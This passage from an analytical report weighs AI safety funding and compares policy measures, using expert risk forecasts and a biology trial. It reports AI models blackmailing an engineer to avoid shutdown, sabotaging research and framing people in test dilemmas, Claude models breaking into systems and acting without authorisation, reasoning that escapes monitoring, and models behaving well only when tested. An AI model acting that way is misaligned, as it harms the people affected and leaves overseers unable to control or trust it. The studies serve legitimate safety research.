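Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provides more than half of the 2026 total. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion in 2026 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). The table's higher figure for 2025 also includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general.

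The totals could easily be wrong by hundreds of millions of dollars. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives it to another, which passes it on. Longview's $200 million is a target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate. By November, the foundation had not published a list of its grants for AI resilience, the programme that includes model safety. Recipients will take years to spend much of the money. For example, Coefficient's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

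Governments' grant schemes are much smaller. The best known is the Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced a total of £27 million. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) dates the announcement to February 2026. Some of the money is private. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropies. In the United States, two federal research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run the AI Forge programme, which offers universities about $1.5 million per project for a year's work. Government institutes also employ their own researchers, but the same people often test models and advise ministers, so an institute's full budget wouldn't show how much it spends on research.

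The biggest gap in the spending figures is developers' in-house research. Developers have no agreed way to count it, since training a model not to deceive its users is both safety work and product development. Their funding for outside researchers is easier to see. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a joint fund of just over $10 million that leading developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023. Manifund thinks the fund is now winding down. The chipmaker Nvidia made a larger commitment in October 2026, when it promised British safety and security researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years.

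### Compared with spending on capabilities

Epoch AI, using reporting by The Information, estimates that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. The training expenses alone were about seven times what all the philanthropists in the table gave that year. The $4.1 billion slightly overstates Anthropic's spending on capabilities, because some of it must have paid for safety training.

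The gap probably widened in 2026. Philanthropic funding roughly tripled, but Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year more than quadrupled from the same period in 2025, to $18.8 billion, according to the market-research firm Sacra. That figure includes the cost of serving customers. Anthropic has also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

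In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. For Anthropic, a third of its 2025 training costs alone would have been about $1.4 billion. No leading developer publicly adopted the target, and the state laws, the EU's AI Act and the White House accord don't set one. In July 2023 OpenAI had made a narrower promise to set aside 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for research on controlling AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

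### Choosing a problem

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* divides the Alignment Project's subject into two questions: how to prevent an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries, and how to design systems that don't try. Progress on the first would help even if nobody answered the second, but the second matters more as models become harder to contain.

A funder also has to decide how soon the research should be useful. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team gave up that aim to work on problems with more direct uses. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic towards work likely to help within about 18 months.

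If developers are moving to near-term problems, philanthropists and governments have a good reason to pay for work on longer-term ones. Developers have a commercial motive to fix faults that annoy today's customers, so a grant for that work may only replace money they would have spent anyway. They have less reason to work on faults that haven't appeared yet. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

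### Choosing an instrument

**Grants** suit problems where nobody knows what the answer will look like. The funder pays whether or not the attempt succeeds. The Alignment Project offers up to £1 million per project, which is enough for a small team but not for experiments on the largest models.

**Prizes** cost the funder much less when everybody fails, but researchers have to finance the work themselves, and the funder has to describe the winning result precisely. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a prize of $5 million to $20 million for frontier developers that start supervised inspections of each other's security. This is a suitable target because it is fairly easy to tell whether an inspection has taken place. The rules for a prize for "solving alignment" would be much harder to write.

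**Laboratories** can keep a team together for years. A public laboratory, like the UK institute, may have access to classified information and has no product to sell, but it has to compete for staff. Geoffrey Irving, once the institute's chief scientist, now leads Resolution, a new alignment organisation to which Coefficient has given $160 million, several times the size of the Alignment Project.

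**Computing credits** let academics run experiments they could not otherwise afford. DIGIT reported that the Alignment Project launched with up to £5 million in credits. Credits can't be used to pay salaries, though, and their stated value may be well above what they cost the company donating them.

**A spending requirement** would bring in far more money than the other instruments, since it would draw on developers' own budgets. It would also encourage them to relabel ordinary product work as safety research. A legislature would need to define safety research narrowly and give an auditor access to developers' accounts, and even then the law would not guarantee results.

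### Choosing recipients

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Its staff first judged each proposal's relevance, feasibility, originality and usefulness, and the strength of the team behind it. They then helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans before outside experts reviewed the proposals. The process is careful but takes months.

A typical grant from Coefficient now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up a safety institute. Speed makes sense if dangerous models may arrive within a few years. But Coefficient provides so much of the money that a mistake by a few people there now affects much of the field.

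Coefficient calls staff time the main limit on its work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. An employer has a reason to describe its vacancies as important, but Manifund's figures also point to a shortage of grantmakers. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give away $40 million this year with about one full-time member of staff. At that rate nobody can check what most grants achieved.

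### Deciding what would count as success

Papers and citations are easy to count but show little about risk. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". In that project Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, such as deception and privacy violations. It succeeded on all ten without making the models less capable.

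This suggests that money for computing power may soon buy more research than money for salaries. A better benchmark score is also now a poor definition of success, because an AI system can produce one on request. A funder could set a harder target before paying, such as "the method halves misbehaviour on tests that the researchers haven't seen, and another team gets the same result on a newer model".

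### From a grant to a lower risk

Research lowers the risk only if several things go right in turn. The expected cut in risk is

$$\text{expected cut} = s \times a \times l \times c$$

Here *s* is the chance that the research succeeds, *a* is the chance that developers then adopt it, *l* is the chance that it still works on later models, and *c* is the cut in risk if all of this happens. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of success, a 50% chance of adoption and a 50% chance of lasting, and would then cut the risk by 20%:

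$$0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.01$$

The project has a 5% chance of cutting the existing risk by a fifth and a 95% chance of having no effect on it. The expected cut is therefore 1% of the existing risk, which would lower a yearly risk of 0.2% to 0.198%. A funder with many such projects should expect most of them to fail, and shouldn't treat a failure as proof that the grant was a mistake.

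| Change to the example | Expected cut |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Chance of success rises from 20% to 30% | 1.5% |
| Chance of adoption rises from 50% to 60% | 1.2% |
| Chance of lasting rises from 50% to 60% | 1.2% |
| Cut in risk rises from 20% to 30% | 1.5% |

In this example, the chance of success and the size of the cut matter most because they start lowest. Making success certain would raise the expected cut to 5%, while making adoption certain would only double it to 2%. But a funder must also consider what each improvement costs. Raising the chance of adoption from 50% to 75% increases the expected cut by as much as raising the chance of success from 20% to 30%, and may be much cheaper if it only means involving a developer's engineers from the start.

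Adoption is also usually partial. If the only developer to adopt a method accounts for a quarter of the risk, the method can cut the total by at most a quarter, however well it works.

The example probably overstates what an ordinary grant achieves. If 60 projects, the number the Alignment Project funded, each cut the remaining risk by 1%, together they would cut the risk by about 45%. £27 million is unlikely to buy that much, because projects overlap and a second solution to the same problem adds little.

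### Does alignment training carry over?

The chance that a safety method will keep working on later models is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. One useful sign is whether training improves a model's behaviour in situations unlike the ones it trained on, because later models will be used in situations nobody has thought of.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on older Claude models, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by doing something clearly wrong. In one, the model has access to a company's emails and can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer about an affair. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The researchers then trained it on different kinds of material and tested it again.

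| Training material | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Good advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The advice was the training material least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to respond. Yet it worked as well as a set of material 28 times larger that closely resembled the test. The model trained on the advice also did best on a broader check for misaligned behaviour. Quality mattered a great deal, as misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

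In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas similar to those in the blackmail test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail when tested. In unfamiliar situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. A funder who had defined success as a low blackmail rate would have judged the worse method a success.

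The techniques were easy to adopt because the researchers worked for the developer, Anthropic, which has used them in every released model since Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues admit that they have no systematic evidence of how the methods work at larger scales, and later events give some reason for doubt. In the summer of 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet in a test by the UK institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames weak operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second problem looks like the behaviour in the fictional dilemmas. The newer training may still have prevented worse behaviour, but nobody has tested a version of Mythos 5 without it.

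In December Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* also found that some training carried over and some didn't, so the two are consistent, but Lindsey's overall judgement is less encouraging. It was made seven months later at the same company, with experience of more capable models. A funder can't put "often" into the formula, so it would be worth paying for a count of which methods failed to carry over, and on which models.

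Results can also fail to carry over between models. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce an OpenAI study in which reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour more widely. They succeeded with one of OpenAI's open-weight models but got much weaker results with others. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

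Some safeguards stop working as models advance. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Research funded by a grant that improved this monitoring in 2024 may be less useful now, even if it was excellent.

Given this evidence, a 50% chance of lasting seems too high for a method that has worked on one family of models. It is more reasonable for a method that several teams have reproduced on different models, which is a good reason to pay for replications.

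### When safety research speeds up AI

Critics of funding safety research argue that the research makes AI products more useful and so speeds up the arrival of dangerous ones. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it in 2017 to teach AI systems what people want. It later helped make ChatGPT a success, which intensified the race between developers.

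Some current safety funding also promotes AI's development and adoption. When it launched the Alignment Project, the UK government argued that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption. One of the 60 funded projects is developing a training method whose results are easier to predict. It will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance.

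The formula can include this effect. Suppose that adopting the method in the example would also raise the risk by 5%, because dangerous abilities would arrive sooner. There is a 10% chance that the research succeeds and the method is adopted (0.2 × 0.5), so the expected increase is 0.5%, which cancels half of the benefit. If adoption raised the risk by 10%, it would cancel all of the benefit. The break-even point is only half of the 20% cut because the cut depends on the method continuing to work on later models, while the speed-up doesn't.

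Defenders of safety funding reply that developers would discover the profitable methods anyway, since they spend billions of dollars on the search. In that case, a grant brings the discovery forward by a few months at most, while the safety benefit may last much longer. A useful method is also more likely to be adopted, because a company under commercial pressure is unlikely to use a safeguard that makes its product worse.

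The reply is fairly convincing for small improvements to methods that developers already use, but less so for a new idea that they had overlooked, as the example of human feedback shows. The reply also weakens the case for the grant, because if developers would have made the discovery a few months later anyway, the public would have had most of the safety benefit without paying for it.

Research on better ways to contain a model, detect sabotage or check whether another country is keeping to a limit on training does little to make the next model more capable. Funders who worry about speeding up AI can favour this work, although developers may not adopt it unless the law requires them to.

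## Comparing how much each measure would lower the risk

Nobody has measured how much an evaluation requirement, a control on computing power or a research programme lowers the risk of catastrophe, and no study compares the three directly. The closest evidence comes from two studies in which experts estimated risks with and without a set of measures. Another study asked experts which measures looked most promising and feasible.

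### Safeguards against an epidemic

The most specific estimates come from the July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They answered again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do. They also estimated the effect of safeguards if AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

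The safeguards came as a package:

- Frontier developers have to keep their models' parameters private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse.
- Major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and look for suspicious orders.

| Assumption | Yearly risk (median expert) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
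| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with the safeguards | 0.4% |

The AI ability adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk, and the safeguards take away 0.85 of them:

$$\frac{1.25 - 0.4}{1.25 - 0.3} = \frac{0.85}{0.95} \approx 89\%$$

So the safeguards remove about 89% of the added risk, or 68% of the total. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the 0.4% alongside 1.5%, which applies to other scenarios, such as one in which AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Using the 1.5% here would change the 89% to 92% but mix answers to two different questions.

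The 89% is closer to a best case than a forecast. The experts assumed the safeguards were in place, so they didn't have to allow for governments that never pass the law or for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Leading developers already try to block jailbreaks, so a new law could account for only part of the fall. Some of the 0.85 points may also come out of the original 0.3%, because screening would stop some attackers who never use AI. All three figures are group medians, and perhaps no single expert gave all of them.

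The estimated baseline risk has also changed. Most of the experts expected the AI abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but in April 2025 the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. If the median expert was right about what this would mean, the risk for 2028 without new safeguards is 1.5% rather than 0.3%, and policies should be compared against the higher figure. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters lowered their 2028 estimates slightly after seeing later results from a laboratory trial with novices.

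### An upper limit on what AI safeguards can do

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a risk model instead of a survey to estimate a similar risk. In the model, AI raises the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to about 1.0% a year. These figures are an upper limit because they assume no new safeguards. A safeguard that completely removed AI's help to attackers would prevent the whole increase, about 12,000 expected deaths a year, but it wouldn't reduce the risk from people who don't use AI.

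Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. With AI's help, their median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and their median expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. Preventing all of that increase would therefore save about 6,000 lives a year. At the study's value of $8.75 million per life, this would be worth about $53 billion a year, compared with $105 billion on the author's figures. Either amount would justify a large budget, but both are very uncertain. The author's 90% range for deaths with AI's help is 1,200 to 305,000 a year.

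The two studies agree more closely on the relative increase in risk than on its level. AI multiplies the yearly probability by four or five in the institute's study, by about seven in the risk model and by six in the reviewers' estimates. However, these estimates aren't independent, because the reviewers had read a draft of the author's reasoning and the superforecasters among them had also taken part in the institute's study.

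### Unspecified measures against 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues covered many more risks in much less detail. Their panel estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, under business as usual and with "pragmatic mitigations". Under business as usual, it put 18 of them above 10%. With the mitigations, five were still above 10%, three at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two at 11% (power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment).

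| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from a model's abilities, whether the cause is misuse, misalignment or an accident. A biological weapon made with AI's help could fall under both, so a government can't add the two reductions.

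The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 120 rated dangerous capabilities, 84 rated weapons and cyberattacks, and 34 rated environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues say that small changes to their scale of harm could move a risk across the 10% line, so it means little that a risk ended up just above it.

The larger problem is that the study didn't specify the mitigations. The researchers told the experts only that organisations and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". They kept the description short because a more specific one, such as a percentage of GDP, might have fixed the experts' attention on a number that meant little to them. But one expert may have imagined strict laws and another a few voluntary filters. The panel expected reasonable efforts to remove a bit less than half of the most relevant risks, but the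 study can't show which efforts would do this, since the researchers didn't ask.

The question itself may also have produced some of the reduction, since few experts would give the same or a higher answer for a world in which people are trying to reduce the risk. Consistent with this, the panel's average severity rating fell for all 24 risks. The probability of catastrophe fell by the most percentage points for some of the largest risks, but Saeri and colleagues can't tell whether that is because these risks are easier to reduce or because higher estimates have more room to fall.

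Experts estimated that the epidemic package would remove 68% of the total risk, while Saeri and colleagues' panel estimated 43% for weapons and cyberattacks. The hazards and periods differ, but the gap makes sense because the epidemic experts assumed that two specific measures were in place, while Saeri and colleagues' panel considered whatever effort seemed realistic. A government should expect a result nearer the lower figure unless it can get its measures adopted in full.

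### Which measures governments might adopt

In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts to judge 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The experts answered in three rounds in January and February 2025. They were unsure whether most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and they thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

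The experts thought the most promising measures were voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. They thought the least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. These ratings combine how desirable a measure is with how feasible it is, so a low rating doesn't mean the measure would fail if a government adopted it.

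By the end, the experts had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most measures. RAND's summary doesn't explain why. The most likely reason is the change of government, since President Trump took office during the study. ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), an unofficial summary, also links the doubts to the American political environment, but it gives the number of experts as 16 instead of 24, so it is only weak support. The Delphi format may also have contributed by exposing the experts to each other's objections.

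The panel's prediction about the federal government has held up so far. But Illinois has since passed a law that requires audits, one of the measures the panel rated lowest. A measure that can't get through Congress may still pass in a state or in Europe.

An adviser or a funder can account for feasibility by multiplying a measure's effect by its chance of adoption. Suppose a mandatory safety standard would cut the risk by 50% but has a 10% chance of becoming law, while a voluntary disclosure scheme would cut it by 10% and has an 80% chance of going ahead. The expected cuts are 5% and 8%, so the disclosure scheme looks better. A legislature that has the votes to pass the standard shouldn't apply this discount, because it can choose between cuts of 50% and 10%.

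### Adding the cuts together

Governments usually adopt several measures, and their combined effect depends on how far they overlap. Suppose 100 attacks would succeed without either of two measures, and one measure stops 40 of them while the other stops 50.

| Overlap | Stopped by both | Stopped in total | Combined cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measures never stop the same attack | 0 | 90 | 90% |
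| The measures work independently | 20 | 70 | 70% |
| Every attack that the weaker measure stops, the stronger one stops too | 40 | 50 | 50% |

If the measures are independent, the first leaves 60% of the attacks and the second leaves half of those:

$$1 - (1 - 0.4)(1 - 0.5) = 1 - 0.3 = 70\%$$

If the stronger measure already stops every attack the weaker one would, the weaker one adds nothing. Together, the two would cut a yearly risk of 0.2% to 0.06% if they were independent, but only to 0.1% if they overlapped fully. Even when measures are independent, each new one adds less. A third measure that stops half of the attacks that get past the first two would stop only 15 more of the original 100.

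Separate estimates of each measure's effect also shouldn't be added together, because they can total more than 100%. In the bioterrorism model, raising the share of science graduates who can make a virus to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, if nothing else changes. Raising only the share of them who would try, to one in a million, leaves expected deaths below 33,000. Making both changes raises expected deaths above 100,000. A safeguard that reversed only the first change would then prevent at least 67% of the deaths, and one that reversed only the second would prevent at least 90%.

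One of the epidemic study's two safeguards acts on the model and the other on the supply of DNA. If they were independent and equally strong, each would need to cut the total risk by about 43% to produce the combined 68%. But they probably aren't independent. The bioterrorism study warns that AI may help attackers get round DNA screening. If so, a failure of the model's safeguards would weaken the screening as well.

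### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers call the use of several layers of protection "defence in depth". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines how well this works for AI by checking seven alignment techniques against seven ways they might fail. It points out that if every technique failed under the same conditions, using all of them would be no safer than using one.

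A small chance that every safeguard fails from the same cause can account for most of the remaining risk. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But if half of each safeguard's failures come from a single cause that defeats all three, they fail together about one time in 20. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely lower that rate.

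Evaluations are especially open to this problem. If a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested, a developer's own tests, a government institute's tests and an auditor's review may all miss the same danger. An investigator who looks for sabotage in records of the model's ordinary use would add more than another team running similar tests.

Policies can share a weakness too. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave developers and governments the main responsibility for reducing the risks. The researchers warn that competition could weaken both groups' efforts at once, because it makes caution expensive for companies and gives them a reason to lobby for weaker rules. If a government relies on companies' voluntary commitments to make up for a weak law, both may fail for the same reason.

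### Measures that depend on each other

Some measures achieve almost nothing alone. Suppose that evaluations identify 80% of the models that would cause a catastrophe, and that a regulator stops 75% of the models they identify. Together, the two measures would cut the risk by 60% (0.8 × 0.75). If no regulator could stop the models and developers ignored the results, the evaluations wouldn't lower the risk at all. A regulator without evaluations would also achieve little, because it wouldn't know which models to stop.

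A panel will rate both of these measures as nearly useless if it judges each alone, but will credit each with the full 60% if it judges each as an addition to the other. Splitting the credit evenly gives 30% each, which wrongly implies that a government could drop one and keep half of the benefit.

A compute cap likewise needs inspections, and safety research needs developers who will adopt the results.

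The value of a measure therefore depends on what a country already has. Britain has skilled testers but no legal power to restrict a model, so it would probably gain more from that power than from another team of testers. A government that has this power but few experts should hire experts first.

Many measures also depend on wide coverage, because attackers can look for the weakest point. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a guide from the think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that roughly 80% of commercial DNA providers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. Partial coverage can still work well as long as attackers can't tell which companies screen, but if they can, they will order from one that doesn't.

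The same problem affects rules for AI developers. If five of six equally capable models have good safeguards, someone who wants help with a weapon will use the sixth, and the risk may fall by much less than five sixths. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* similarly notes that a country that regulates dangerous capabilities may still be at risk from models built elsewhere.

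### How to compare the three main measures

The evidence for evaluation requirements is indirect. If a bad test result led a developer to adopt the safeguards in the epidemic study, the requirement could account for some of the fall in risk. But the study doesn't show how often that would happen, and a legislature could require the safeguards without waiting for a test. The study also included keeping model parameters private and DNA screening, which evaluation laws don't usually require.

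None of these studies estimates the effect of a compute cap or a research budget. Both measures are aimed largely at loss of control and automated AI research, where experts have fewer past events to learn from than for epidemics or cybercrime. The lack of an estimate is not a reason to rank these measures last, because a government that funded only measures with published estimates would concentrate on the risks that are easiest to study.

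Researchers could fill much of this gap with existing methods. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study of how effective and practical different mitigations would be. To compare the three main measures, the study would need to describe each one precisely, including who must comply and what happens if they don't, and ask the same experts about the same catastrophe over the same period. The experts would estimate the risk with no measures, with each measure alone, with each pair and with all three, giving eight estimates per threat model. The results would still be opinions, but they would show which measures the experts thought overlapped and which they thought depended on each other.

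The number of estimates doubles with every measure added. Covering all combinations of RAND's 11 categories would take 2,048 estimates, so the researchers would have to choose a few packages that a government might adopt. They should also ask what each package would cost, since one that removes 40% of the risk may be better than one that removes 50% but costs ten times as much.

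## Telling a lower risk from a lower estimate

Suppose a government's estimate of the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic falls from 1% to 0.5% after it introduces a policy. The policy may have halved the risk, or the risk may not have changed. An estimate can change for four reasons, but the risk has fallen only if the world changed.

| Reason | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
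| **The world changed** | Someone can name what changed, when, and which step towards a catastrophe became harder | DNA suppliers start screening orders, so fewer attackers can get what they need |
| **The assessor learned something** | The new fact was already true when the assessor made the old estimate | A trial finds that existing models help novices less than experts thought |
| **The definition or scope changed** | The old figure moves too when someone recalculates it under the new definition | The new figure leaves out accidental releases |
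| **The assessor or the scale changed** | The gap shrinks when the same people answer both times and the analyst combines their answers in the same way | The old figure was a mean and the new one is a median |

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean estimate was more than three times the median. An analyst who published the mean one year and the median the next could have reported a fall of more than two thirds, even if no researcher had changed their estimate.

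The risk and the estimate can also fall at different times. If a developer fixes a weakness in January and the assessor hears about it in June, the risk falls in January but the estimate doesn't fall until June. A policy that started in March did not contribute to the reduction in risk, even though the estimate fell after the policy started.

### Why information alone can't be expected to lower an estimate

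New evidence can move an estimate up or down, but a consistent assessor can't expect it to move down on average. An assessor who expects to give a lower figure next month should already be giving it today. For a test that either flags a model or clears it, the rule is

$$P(D) = P(F) \times P(D \mid F) + P(C) \times P(D \mid C)$$

*D* means that the model is dangerous, *F* that the test flags it and *C* that the test clears it. The left side is today's estimate, and the right side is the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by the probability of each test result.

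Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total | Chance that a model in this group is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 | 90 | 170 | 47% |
| **Cleared** | 20 | 810 | 830 | 2.4% |
| **All models** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

The test changes the estimate for each model a lot, but the weighted average of the two later estimates is still 10% (0.17 × 47% + 0.83 × 2.4%). The number of dangerous models also stays at 100.

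The risk falls if a regulator withholds the flagged models. Only 20 of the 1,000 models are then both dangerous and released, so the chance that a given model is both falls from 10% to 2%. However, 90 safe models are also kept off the market. A testing requirement therefore lowers the risk by changing what regulators or developers do. Developers can act even before the test, by making their models safer because they know that someone will check.

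The number of dangerous models that reach the public depends on how the regulator uses the test. If it withholds only half of the flagged models, chosen at random, 60 dangerous ones reach the public instead of 20. If developers can submit an unchanged model twice and count the better result, a dangerous model has a 36% chance of getting through, assuming that the test's errors on the two attempts are unrelated, so 36 would reach the public instead of 20.

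In this example the estimate for any one model will probably fall, because the test clears 83% of models. The average stays at 10% because the few rises (from 10% to 47%) are much larger than the many falls (from 10% to 2.4%). A government that sees one clean result will lower its estimate by about three quarters. It can reasonably worry less about that model, but it can't conclude that testing has made models safer. If developers publish only their good results, the public will see only the estimates that fell.

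### The Active Site trial

A laboratory trial in 2025 lowered a panel's estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, with no policy involved. Active Site, a non-profit that tests how useful AI is in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they were trying to make was harmless.

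The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone got a stocked laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

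Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the trial's five individual tasks. For example, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

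The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many participants would complete the core tasks.

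| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Virologists (median)** | 30% | 40% |
| **Superforecasters (median)** | 8% | 16% |
| **All forecasters (median)** | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists probably knew the laboratory work best, yet their predictions were the furthest out.

The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts, and their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial had tested models that already existed at the time of the first survey, so the drop reflected what the forecasters had learned rather than a fall in the risk. If a government had passed a DNA-screening law during those three months, its supporters could have claimed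 that it cut the risk by a third.

Of the 65 people who answered twice, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, so most did not lower them, despite the institute's summary. Some may have changed their estimates because they saw what others had written, rather than because of the trial. One of the institute's charts also has 0.2% where the text has 0.3%, because, according to a footnote, one figure covers those 65 people and the other covers all 77. Changing who is counted can therefore shift this median by as much as the trial did.

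A different result could have raised the estimate. The institute asked what the forecasters would think if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group. Their median for the outbreak rose to 0.7%. Imagine a forecaster who starts at 0.3%, and who would move to 0.7% after a result like that and to 0.2% after any other. To be consistent, this forecaster must think that the large effect has a 20% chance:

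$$0.2 \times 0.7\% + 0.8 \times 0.2\% = 0.3\%$$

The forecaster's estimate has an 80% chance of falling, although the trial does not change the risk. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's authors, advises companies to decide in advance which results would trigger safeguards, so that such results lead to action. It also advises building the safeguards early, because some take months to develop.

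### Whether the result holds for later models

The trial's author at METR calls it a snapshot of mid-2025 and notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running. How well the result applies to newer models depends on why the novices failed. A better model could have made a large difference if the advice was wrong, but improved written advice might not have helped much if the novices lacked practical skill.

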